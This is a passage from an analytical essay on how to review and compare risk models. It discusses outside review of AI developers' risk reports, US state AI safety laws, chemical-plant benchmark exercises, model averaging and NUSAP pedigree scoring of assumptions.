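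The veto is the hardest of these conditions to defend, because if a company can stop publication, readers can't tell whether the favourable reviews they see are typical. Anthropic made no changes to METR's 2025 review and asked for only one small rewording in the March 2026 review. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, and it reports that companies had no editorial control over the *Frontier Risk Report*. By contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about one of OpenAI's coding models before publication.

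Secrecy also limits what readers can learn from a finished review. Anthropic settled some of METR's objections in private messages, so the public knows that those objections were settled but not always why. METR reduced this problem by publishing both versions of its 2026 reviews and listing the issues it had removed.

Reviewers without access to private evidence can check less. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written from public evidence alone, points out that only three experts gave feedback on the model's ability to help with chemical weapons. It agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that no third party appeared to have checked the private evidence.

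A reviewer also needs employees who can speak freely. METR wanted to interview several Anthropic employees to check the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Chan, OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns". Whichever account is right, employees elsewhere may now be more careful about what they tell a reviewer.

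Finally, someone has to respond to the findings. After the Lewis report, the US nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary. METR has no such authority over Anthropic, which can revise its report or leave it unchanged. Anthropic can also choose not to have a review. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from very low to low. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have requested an outside review of that report but had not done so.

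### What the rules require

Four sets of rules now cover the risk assessments of leading AI developers, but none requires an outsider to check whether a risk model has the right structure.

| Rules | What developers must do about scenarios | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), voluntary | Develop scenarios for each serious risk they identify, and model them | Independent evaluators test the AI model, with some exceptions |
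| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk | Describe how they use third parties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California | The same as California |
| Illinois's SB 315, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as California | An independent audit of compliance every year |

The European code comes closest to regulating the structure of risk models, because it calls for scenarios as well as tests of what an AI model can do. It also calls for independent evaluators, but they examine the AI model rather than the risk model, and they can do that thoroughly without asking which scenarios the developer rejected.

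California and New York have the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments, but they can apparently comply by disclosing that none did. Earlier drafts of the New York law included a third-party audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped it.

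Illinois restored that idea in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. These conditions are stronger than those METR has worked under, because the developer has no right to veto an unfavourable report.

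The auditor, however, has the narrower task of checking whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer could pass every year with a framework that omits an important scenario. The auditor must recommend improvements where the developer has departed from the requirements, but has no duty to look for risks that the framework leaves out.

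The law also limits its definition of catastrophic risk to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A thousand attacks that each cost $10 million would not count, although together they would do $10 billion of damage. Cyberattacks count only if the AI system acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. In all nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios, human attackers use AI as a tool, so the scenarios would seem to fall outside the definition even when the damage is enormous.

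The Illinois law lets developers follow a federal law instead if that law meets certain conditions, including requiring independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". An auditor with this broader task could reasonably ask how the developer chose its scenarios. Illinois could have its own auditors examine this too by requiring developers to hand over the scenarios they considered and dropped, with reasons. New South Wales already requires this for some of the events that a HAZOP team decides not to act on.

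## What does comparing rival models reveal about structure?

Several teams can model the same system separately, compare their results and trace each difference to its cause, though this takes more work than reviewing a finished model. European safety institutes have run several of these benchmark exercises for chemical plants since the late 1980s. The teams' estimates for the same accident sometimes differed by a factor of a thousand or more, and some of the largest gaps arose because the teams disagreed about what the accident was.

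### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The comparison of seven teams' analyses mentioned earlier came from the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. The teams studied a store that supplied ammonia to a fertiliser factory. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and unloading points for ships and trucks. The organisers invented new surroundings for the plant to keep its identity secret. They allowed only one visit and relayed all later questions, so the teams may have misunderstood the plant more often than analysts who work closely with its staff would.

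*EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, reports that seven teams each looked for hazards differently. Some used HAZOP or a structured what-if review. Others started from a release of ammonia and worked back to its causes, or applied national checklists based on past accidents. All seven found the accidents that the group judged most severe, but each team also had scenarios that other teams lacked.

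That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the group's idea of the most severe accidents came from its own lists, so an accident that all seven teams missed could not count against them. The organisers also kept their detailed comparison of the lists private. Their public reports don't give the number of scenarios that the lists shared, which might have helped to estimate how many every team had missed. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that the agreement concerned accidents that could hurt people outside the plant. They add that extending it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to find hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

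The teams then estimated the frequency of a shared set of accidents. The first results varied so much that the organisers had everyone repeat the work with the same pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
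| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams' estimates for the discharge pipe differed mostly because their assumptions did. They assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some assumed the pipe was in use all year while one assumed only 20 hours. Once they agreed on these points, nearly all of the disagreement disappeared. In the last row, the common assumptions widened the spread, although the text of the project's final report lists only the truck-unloading arm as an exception to the general improvement.

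In the most instructive case, the truck-unloading arm, one team's estimate was 350 times higher than the next highest. That team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. It found failure data only for the first cause and had to guess the other three, which made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic and point out that the teams agree much better without it.

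The guesses may well have been too high. But a truck driving off with the arm attached is an ordinary mistake, and someone should check whether the other teams' failure data covered it. An organiser who discards the outlier to tidy the results may lose the only model that includes a real cause.

The teams agreed more closely on rankings. All six that estimated frequencies ranked the bursting truck tank as the least likely accident. The seventh team instead counted how many independent faults or mistakes had to coincide for each accident to happen. The team found that the tank burst needed only one or two, so it ranked this accident among the most likely. This method counts the barriers against an accident but ignores how strong each one is.

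### When "catastrophic rupture" means three different things

The teams' estimates of the damage differed too. They all analysed the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, but some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke while the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof broke. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise, above every frequency factor.

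The teams calculated how far from one of the pressurised tanks the gas could still kill 1% of the people exposed. Their answers ranged from 570 metres to 3.8 kilometres. A town planner relying on this distance could allow houses on a large area of land under one team's analysis but have to keep it empty under another's. A developer who had seen the range of answers could hire the team whose answer suited them.

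The teams that calculated the risk to the local population all agreed that it was far above the Dutch limit. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the limit was 10 deaths and the estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. Agreement was easier because the organisers had placed an unrealistically dense population close to the plant.

Lauridsen and colleagues hoped to measure separately how much of the spread came from parameters, from the form of the models and from missing events. To isolate the effect of form, they needed to give every model the same inputs, but this was impossible because the models' events only partly overlapped. They could quantify the parameter differences but only describe the structural ones.

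### The earlier exercise and the hydrogen station

ASSURANCE followed an exercise with 11 teams between 1988 and 1990, also on an ammonia plant. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the earlier exercise found very large differences but could not analyse their sources in enough detail, so the later project compared results after each stage. A project record on CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes one useful idea from the earlier exercise. One team planned to run a risk program in both a quick and a detailed mode, while the Dutch environment ministry ran the same program in quick mode. Comparing the two quick runs would show the effect of the team, and comparing the first team's quick and detailed runs would show the effect of the method.

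Pasman and Fabiano conclude in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments* that the spread in the two ammonia exercises had narrowed but its root causes remained. They also criticise the Dutch solution, which was to require everyone by law to use one version of one program with fixed settings. This prevents a company from choosing a program because it gives a lower risk, but it removes the disagreement without making the answer more accurate. If the program leaves out a type of accident, every analysis in the country that relies on the program may leave out that type too.

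Ham, Marangon and colleagues, in *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, describe a similar exercise in which nine partners assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station. In the first stage, the partners chose their own scenarios and methods. One group put more than 20 scenarios in the red (unacceptable) zone of its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, while another put all of its scenarios in the green zone. The two groups had divided the axes differently, so it is hard to tell how much they disagreed about the station itself. Assumptions about hydrogen also varied widely, with the probability that a leak never catches fire ranging from zero to 85%.

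These results were so hard to compare that the organisers added a second stage, in which six partners calculated the effects of four precisely defined leaks. In one, hydrogen escapes through an 8-millimetre hole into the container that houses the compressor. The partners' estimates of how fast it would escape were fairly close, from 0.8 to 1.4 kilograms a second. But their estimates of the pressure from an explosion ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, and 0.3 bar is enough to destroy an ordinary building. Ham and colleagues think the difference probably comes from assumptions about the container's walls, because the pressure keeps rising until the walls give way and let it out.

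Fixing the leaks in advance made this disagreement easy to find, but it also prevented any partner from revealing a scenario that the others had missed. An exercise therefore needs a first stage in which partners list scenarios themselves and a second in which the scenarios are fixed. The organisers should publish the lists from the first stage.

### What field measurements add

The accidents in these models rarely happen at chemical plants, so the exercises could only compare the teams' results with one another. Predictions of how a gas cloud spreads can be checked against measurements, because researchers have released ammonia outdoors and measured it. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 teams from North America and Europe tried to reproduce the results of two sets of these tests. The first set, in Nevada in 1983, used releases of 10 to 41 tonnes each, and the second, in Sweden in 1993 and 1994,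 used releases of less than a kilogram a second.

*Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports that model predictions at a given distance spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Detailed airflow simulations were not better as a class than simple formulas, and teams that used the same program usually got different answers.

The measurements were most useful where teams agreed. Several teams used a program called PHAST. The table shows results for one Swedish test, in parts per million, from *Summary of results from the Jack Rabbit III international model inter-comparison exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022).

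| | 20 metres | 70 metres | 238 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three PHAST teams | 4,256 to 4,268 | 2,556 to 2,766 | 227 to 437 |
| A fourth PHAST team, DNV | 11,592 | 1,541 | 161 |
| Measured | 14,190 | 1,100 | 70 |

Three teams' predictions of the ammonia concentration at 20 metres agreed to within 0.3%, but the true concentration was more than three times higher. HSE (2022), the British safety regulator, explains why in its slides. The recorded temperature and pressure implied that the ammonia left the nozzle as vapour, so every PHAST group except DNV modelled it that way. It was almost all liquid, but without the measurements DNV would have looked like the outlier.

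In the Nevada tests, most of the models also predicted too little ammonia far from the release. Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed this shared error.

The field measurements had been public for decades, so some modellers may have adjusted their programs to fit them. The comparison with them also tests only one part of a risk model. Releasing ammonia on purpose shows where the cloud goes, but not how often tanks burst or what else could make them burst. The exercise is unusually easy to check because ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise*, a web page from a British committee on dispersion modelling, offers all the teams' submissions for download.

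### Combining two models

Someone who has several models and one decision to make often wants a single answer. The usual way to get one is to give each model Mᵢ a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of an event X is then

P(X) = Σ wᵢ P(X | Mᵢ)

When the models predict a quantity such as annual damage, the combined variance has two parts:

total variance = Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)²

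Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation from each model, and μ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them.

In an invented example, one model of AI-assisted fraud assumes that AI only helps existing gangs. It has a mean of $20 million a year and a standard deviation of $5 million. A second model assumes that AI also brings in new gangs. It has a mean of $100 million a year and a standard deviation of $20 million. The analyst gives the first model a weight of 70% and the second 30%.

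- Combined mean: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44
- Variance within models: 0.7 × 5² + 0.3 × 20² = 137.5
- Variance between models: 0.7 × (20 − 44)² + 0.3 × (100 − 44)² = 1,344
- Total variance: 1,481.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 38.5

Disagreement between the models accounts for 91% of the variance. Better estimates of the parameters in either model could remove at most the other 9%, so the analyst should find out whether new gangs are appearing. The average, around $44 million, is a poor summary because damage near that amount is very unlikely under both models.

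An analyst can also easily influence the result through the choice of weights. The mean is $28 million with weights of 90% and 10%, and $60 million with equal weights. Without data, nobody could show that either choice was wrong.

Equal weights also favour an assumption that several models share. Averaging the four PHAST results at 20 metres gives about 6,100 parts per million, because the same mistake counts three times. Treating the three vapour models as one and giving it half the weight raises the average to 7,900, which is closer to the measured value but still little more than half of it. The analyst can make even this partial correction only by knowing that the three teams made the same assumption.

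### Letting the data choose the weights

Bayesian model averaging replaces some of this judgement with evidence. The analyst starts with a prior weight for each model, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what later happened, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose one model predicts two successful attacks a year and another predicts six, and the analyst gives them equal weight. Five successful attacks then happen in a year. If attacks are independent and occur at a steady rate, the probability of exactly five is 3.6% under the first model and 16% under the second. The second model's weight rises from 50% to 82%.

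Comparing rival models against observed events works well when the events are frequent, but it barely works for catastrophes. Suppose one model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, another gives 0.01%, and both start with equal weight. After ten years without a catastrophe, the weight of the first model falls only from 50% to 48%. A company that presents those ten years as strong support for the second model greatly overstates the evidence. Data on smaller incidents would help only if the two models made different predictions about them.

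The method also assumes that one of the models is right. Suppose that 14 attacks happen in the first example instead of five. If the model that predicts six were right, 14 or more attacks would happen in only about one year in 275, so that model is probably wrong too. Bayesian model averaging still gives it a weight of more than 99.99%, because the other model fits even worse. The analyst therefore needs a separate check on whether any of the models fits the evidence.

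### What if the argument is wrong?

One way to allow for a missing model is to add "none of these is right" to the list. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) proposed a simple version in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses risks such as a disaster at a particle collider. If A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

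Suppose a model puts the probability of a disaster at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the probability of disaster is one in ten thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is 100 times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if more precise calculations inside the model lowered its estimate to 10⁻¹², the total would stay at about 10⁻⁷. To reduce the total, the analyst would have to make the argument itself more reliable.

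A second, independent argument would make an undetected error much less likely to matter. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both depend on an assumption that has a one in two thousand chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in two thousand, about 500 times higher. Two safety arguments that rely on the same test of an AI system's goals would have this problem.

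The formula is mainly useful for challenging claims of extreme safety, and it matters much less for large estimates. If a model's risk estimate is already 5%, the same allowance for a flaw leaves it at 5%.

The weakest part of this correction is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. The model can't be used to estimate this figure, because the figure applies only when the model is wrong. A developer could make the correction negligible by choosing one in ten million, while a campaigner could choose one in ten and get a total of one in ten thousand, whatever the original argument was. A reviewer should ask what supports the chosen value apart from the argument itself, such as the record of similar technologies, and recalculate the total with other values.

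### Correcting a model against measurements

A discrepancy term is an explicit allowance for the difference between a model and reality. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan (2001) gave the standard statistical treatment in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In simplified form,

measurement = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

The modeller estimates the discrepancy from past comparisons and adds it, with its uncertainty, to new predictions. For quantities that vary over a wide range, a ratio is often easier to use. The table gives the measured concentration divided by the prediction in three of the Nevada tests for a version of ALOHA, an emergency planning program. It is based on figures from Gant and colleagues.

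| Distance | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 4 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 800 metres | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

At 800 metres the model predicts too little ammonia, and multiplying its output by 2.8 would roughly correct this. At 100 metres it predicts about twice the actual amount, so the same correction would make its prediction about six times too high. A modeller with data from both distances can vary the correction with distance, but one with data only from 800 metres would not know that the error changes direction.

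Unlike averaging, discrepancy terms do not require any model to be true, and they can reveal errors that all the models share, because they compare each model with reality. But estimating them requires measurements from conditions similar to those being predicted. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, the analyst would have to guess the discrepancy, and could choose a small one to make the model look reliable.

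A correction ratio also cannot restore a missing scenario, because the scenario contributes zero to the model and zero times any ratio is zero.

### Reporting the results separately

An analyst can also present each model's result separately, beside the assumptions that produced it, instead of combining the results. For the fraud example, the report would give $20 million if AI only helps existing gangs and $100 million if it also brings in new ones. Readers can then see why the models disagree and what evidence would settle the question. If every model leads to the same decision, as with the ammonia store and the Dutch limit, nobody needs to agree on how to weight the models.

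When rival models are reported separately and lead to different decisions, the reader still has to weigh them, often with less knowledge than the modellers. People can also still steer the outcome through their choice of models, either by adding an extreme one to make the experts seem hopelessly divided and delay a decision, or by leaving out the most alarming one to win approval.

The true value may also lie outside the range of the models' results, because every model may share the same omission. In the ammonia comparison, all 15 measured concentrations fell between the lowest and highest predictions. But in the Swedish test above, the highest prediction at 20 metres was about 200 times the lowest, so the range would be little help to someone deciding how far to evacuate.

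When models disagree about structure, it is usually better to report their results separately first, so that readers can see why the models disagree. If the decision requires an average, it can be added afterwards, provided readers can see how the answer changes with the weights.

### A chain and its rival

Many AI risk models use a single chain of events, so it is important to distinguish an omission from a difference of opinion. In another invented example, two teams estimate the chance that a criminal group with AI help shuts down a hospital's computers. The first team models one path, which starts with phishing. The second team includes two more ways in and lets the later steps depend on how the attackers entered.

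| Way in | Gets in | Gains administrator rights | Avoids detection | Shuts down systems | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 30% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Compromised software supplier | 15% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Bribed employee | 5% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.0% |

The first team's answer is 1.2%, from the top row. If the three routes are independent, the second team's answer is 1 − 0.988 × 0.955 × 0.99, or 6.6%. Both teams use the same numbers for phishing, so a reviewer who checked only the first team's figures would find nothing to correct.

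The extra routes alone explain little of the gap. The chance of getting in by at least one route is 43%, and multiplying this by the first team's figures for the later steps gives only 1.7%. Most of the increase arises because the probabilities of the later steps depend on the route. Attackers who arrive in a supplier's update already have administrator rights and are harder to notice. A single chain could represent this correctly if its later probabilities were averages over all the routes, but an expert picturing a phishing attack is unlikely to produce those averages.

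The two models also support different decisions. If staff training halves the success rate of phishing, the risk falls by half, to 0.6%, in the first model, but only from 6.6% to 6.0% in the second. Under the second model, the hospital would do better to check its suppliers' updates.

Averaging the two answers with equal weights would give 3.9%, but the teams should also try to resolve their disagreement. The second model contains the first, so they differ over whether two routes exist and what attackers can do once inside. The hospital can find out whether its suppliers' software runs with administrator rights. If it does, the first team should add that route, and its unrevised model should not keep half the weight.

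The larger model is not necessarily better. Most of its total may come from steps for which the team had no data, as with the truck-unloading arm. It may also count some attacks twice, for example when a bribed employee helps to send the phishing email. Comparing the models helps the teams find questions to investigate, but it does not show which team is right.

### Have independent teams modelled the same AI risk?

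No published exercise appears to have compared risk models that different teams built for the same AI system and threat. The closest examples compare estimates made within a single model structure. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report mostly assigned their own probabilities to the same six premises. In SaferAI's ransomware study, human experts and language models gave estimates for the same attack steps. Such comparisons can reveal disagreement about parameters, but they are poorly suited to showing that the model is missing a route to harm.

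The chemical exercises suggest how to run a proper comparison of AI risk models. The organisers would give every team the same description of an AI system, its safeguards and its users. Two teams would follow SaferAI's method, two would use Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy, and two would use STPA. Having two teams per method would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people, which was also the plan for the earlier ammonia exercise.

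1. Each team lists its own scenarios, and the organisers publish all the lists.
2. The teams agree on precise definitions of a few scenarios. "The model helps with a cyberattack" could mean anything from correcting a phishing email to running the whole operation.
3. Each team models those scenarios separately.
4. The teams repeat the work with the same basic assumptions, such as the number of criminal groups, to see which differences remain.
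5. The organisers ask about every outlier, especially one that includes a cause the others left out.

Experiments could test predictions for some steps, as the ammonia releases in Nevada did for gas clouds. Researchers could measure how often people break into a test network with and without an AI system's help, and compare the result with each team's prediction. Like the Nevada releases, this would test a link in the model but not the list of scenarios.

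Teams can also review the same existing risk analysis instead of each building their own model, which takes less work. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes an exercise in which national teams from Central and Eastern Europe each reviewed one analysis of a chemical plant, as a government inspector would, and the organisers compared the reviews. Several auditors could do this with one AI developer's risk report. They would be less likely to think of new scenarios than teams starting from scratch, but the developer would learn whether its result depended on which auditor it hired.

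Whoever pays for a comparison can still influence it. A developer could invite only teams that use similar methods, fix the scenarios before the teams have listed their own, or leave out a model that disagrees with the rest. An outside body should therefore choose the teams, and each team should be free to publish its own model whatever the others conclude.

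## How does NUSAP grade the assumptions in a model?

NUSAP is a way to examine the assumptions in a single model. Experts grade the evidence behind each number or assumption, then look at how much the result depends on it. Comparing rival models, by contrast, can expose a doubtful assumption only if at least one team has made a different one. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed NUSAP in 1990, and the Netherlands later included it in official guidance on uncertainty in environmental assessments. Until then, according to *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), people who studied uncertainty in simulation models had relied mainly on mathematical techniques.

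### Five entries for one number

NUSAP is an acronym for five entries that should accompany any number used in policy. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains each one in its guidance. The example here is an invented estimate of the cost of a ransomware attack.

| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number itself | 2 million |
| Unit | What the number measures, sometimes with a date | US dollars per attack, at 2025 prices |
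| Spread | The range or random error | Within a factor of two |
| Assessment | A judgement of how reliable the number is | Probably too low, because victims leave out lost business |
| Pedigree | The quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the number | 5 out of 16 |

An ordinary error bar gives only the spread. Suppose two analysts both estimate that 20% of phishing attacks succeed, give or take five percentage points. One counted the successes in 250 recorded attacks, and the other made a confident guess. A reader should trust the first estimate more because it is based on data, and the pedigree records that difference.

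### Scoring the evidence

Experts assign pedigree scores using a matrix that describes the evidence needed for each score. Different fields use different matrices. This one, which has been reworded, is for pollution data.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measures exactly the right thing | Controlled experiments or many direct measurements | The best method in a mature field | Agrees with independent measurements of the same thing over a long period |
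| 3 | Measures something very close | A few direct measurements, or uncontrolled field data | A reliable method in common use | Compared with independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Measures something different but well correlated | Indirect measurements or results from a model | An acceptable method, with limited agreement about its reliability | Compared with data that are not independent |
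| 1 | Weakly correlated with the right thing | An educated guess or rule of thumb | A preliminary method of unknown reliability | Only a weak, indirect check |
| 0 | No clear connection | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | No check at all |

A high score on one criterion doesn't guarantee a high score on another. For example, excellent laboratory measurements of the wrong thing would score high for empirical basis and low for proxy.

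One of the first uses of this matrix was on the Dutch estimate of the vapours that paint gives off, described by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*. Part of the vapour comes from thinner that people add when they use the paint. In four of the five sectors of the paint market, the figure for thinner scored 2 for proxy, 1 for empirical basis, 2 for method and 0 for validation. To get its strength, the analyst divides the total by the highest possible total:

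strength = (2 + 1 + 2 + 0) / (4 × 4) = 5/16 ≈ 0.31

So the figure was an educated guess, made by an acceptable method, that nobody had checked. By comparison, the figure for do-it-yourself paint sales scored 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 3, for a strength of 0.81.

### Strength against influence

A weak input does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. NUSAP therefore includes a diagnostic diagram, which plots each input's strength against its influence on the result. The estimate of influence usually comes from a sensitivity analysis.

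| | Little influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | No action needed | The result is uncertain, but for reasons that the analyst understands |
| Weak evidence | Low priority | Danger zone |

In the paint study, experts gave each input a probability distribution as well as a pedigree. In a simulation, total emissions for 1998 came to about 52,000 tonnes, with 95% of the results within 15% of that. On the diagram, the most problematic input was the percentage of solvent in imported paint, which had a strength of only 0.28. Other important inputs were the thinner used in industry, the overlap between import and sales statistics, and imports too small to appear in the statistics. The last two are doubts about structure, because an overlap means the same paint is counted twice and a reporting threshold means some paint is left out.

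The paint study also shows a limit of these four criteria, none of which covers the motives of whoever supplies the data. A trade body for paint manufacturers compiled the sales figures. In two sectors these figures scored 0 for validation, but their strength was still about 0.7 because they scored high on the other criteria. The interviewers looked separately for motivational bias and found four conceivable sources of it in how people produced the data.

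The second case in the same paper was TIMER, an energy model used for a United Nations climate report. It has about 300 variables. The researchers varied them from 0.5 to 1.5 times their usual values, and selected 39 that had a strong effect or that one of the modellers considered especially uncertain. Nineteen experts discussed these variables in three groups and then scored them individually. They used a fifth criterion, the quality of the underlying theory, because theories of how energy systems change are still at an early stage.

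Three inputs came close to the danger zone: the population scenario, structural change in the economy, and improvements in energy efficiency that happen regardless of price. The diagram had error bars showing how much the experts disagreed, whereas the paint study published only one score per criterion. Van der Sluijs and colleagues used both cases to set priorities for further work but reported no resulting change to either model.

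Applying NUSAP to TIMER also revealed a weakness in the diagram. The sensitivity analysis measures influence within the model, so if the model represents something badly, the analysis may underestimate how much it matters. Van der Sluijs and colleagues cite a variable for the depletion of nuclear fuel, which had very weak support and only moderate influence, but might have had more influence if the model had represented it better. A missing scenario is the extreme case, because it has no influence in the model at all.

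### From numbers to assumptions

Many structural choices have no error bar. An analyst can try a range of values for a pipe's failure rate, but testing a different assumption about how the pipe fails may require a new model. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) adapts pedigree scoring to such choices. It scores each assumption from 0 to 2 by how much room it leaves for the analyst's own preferences, with a lower score meaning more room.

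| Criterion | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | Lack of time, money or data hardly affected the choice | Without such limits, the analyst would have assumed something totally different |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives | Plenty of alternatives |
| Agreement among peers | Many other analysts would assume the same | Few would |
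| Agreement among stakeholders | Many of the people affected would assume the same | Few would |
| Views and interests of the analyst | The choice hardly depends on them | The choice is sensitive to them |
| Influence on results | Only a local effect | Largely determines the final result |

The sixth criterion matters most when the analyst has a stake in the answer. Scorers judge whether someone with different views or interests would probably have chosen differently. They do not have to decide whether the analyst was biased, which Kloprogge and colleagues consider impossible to establish, partly because analysts are unaware of some of the influences on them. This makes the criterion easier to raise in a meeting, because scorers can give a low score without accusing anyone.

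The criterion on the analyst's views and interests is also easy to leave out. Boone, Van der Stede and colleagues (2010), in *NUSAP*, scored 13 key assumptions in a model of salmonella in minced pork using only four of the criteria, omitting this one and agreement among stakeholders. They may have had good reasons, but a company could use the same short version to avoid awkward questions about its analysts' interests.

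The full method has seven steps:

1. List the assumptions in every stage of the calculation, including the unstated ones. Ask other analysts, and preferably stakeholders, to check the list.
2. Rank the assumptions by their influence on the result, and select the most important.
3. Discuss each selected assumption, one criterion at a time. Everyone then scores it privately.
4. Plot the average score against the influence. The assumptions with low scores and strong influence are the weak links.
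5. Look at the individual scores to see why each assumption is weak and where the scorers disagree.
6. Test the effect of the weak links, replace them, or repeat the calculation with several alternatives.
7. Tell readers which assumptions are weak, what the alternatives were and how far the result depends on them.

### Deaths from ozone

Kloprogge and colleagues tried the method on an official Dutch forecast, published in 2000, of deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone up to 2030. The forecasters started with scenarios for the population and economy. From these they estimated emissions, then ozone levels, then how many people would breathe the ozone, and finally the number of deaths and emergency admissions.

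The researchers drew up a list of 18 assumptions from documents and interviews, and the participants in a workshop added six. Three people had cancelled shortly beforehand, so only five scored the assumptions, including a note-taker and the facilitator, who had helped to develop the method. They judged 14 of the assumptions important enough to score, and four of those turned out to be weak links:

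- The only uncertainty in the step from ozone levels to health effects is in the relative risk, which compares how often exposed and unexposed people die or fall ill.
- The global background level of ozone stays constant.
- The worst weather for ozone now will also be the worst in future.
- Emission rates and economic activity develop in a coordinated way across Europe.

The participants also ranked the first assumption as the most important. It is a direct criticism of the forecast's error bar, which left out every doubt about that step except the uncertainty in one parameter.

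Only the weather assumption was on the researchers' original list. The participants supplied the other three, which is good evidence for including people who did not draw up the list. But the forecast had already been published, so the exercise could not change it. Kloprogge and colleagues recommend scoring assumptions during an assessment, while the analysts can still revise them.

Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, argue from four case studies that NUSAP works on complex models as well as simple ones. The paint, energy and ozone cases show that people can carry out the scoring and find it useful for setting priorities, but researchers didn't test whether assumptions with low scores are more likely to be wrong in any of the three. Someone could now test this for the ozone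 forecast by checking which of its assumptions, such as the constant background level, held up to 2020 and comparing the results with the workshop scores.

### What the average hides

The scores rank evidence, but the steps between them may not be equal. Moving from speculation to an educated guess may be a much smaller improvement than moving from a few measurements to many, yet adding the scores treats these improvements as equal. It also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. A number scored 4, 4, 4 and 0 gets the same strength as one scored 3 on all four criteria, even though nobody has checked the first number.

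This affected the ozone results. The table compares one of the weak links with an assumption that did not make the list.

| Criterion | Background ozone stays constant | Harm rises in proportion to the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Plausibility | 0 | 1.4 |
| Choice space | 0 | 0.2 |
| Agreement among peers | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Agreement among stakeholders | 0.4 | 1.0 |
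| Views and interests of the analyst | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.1 |
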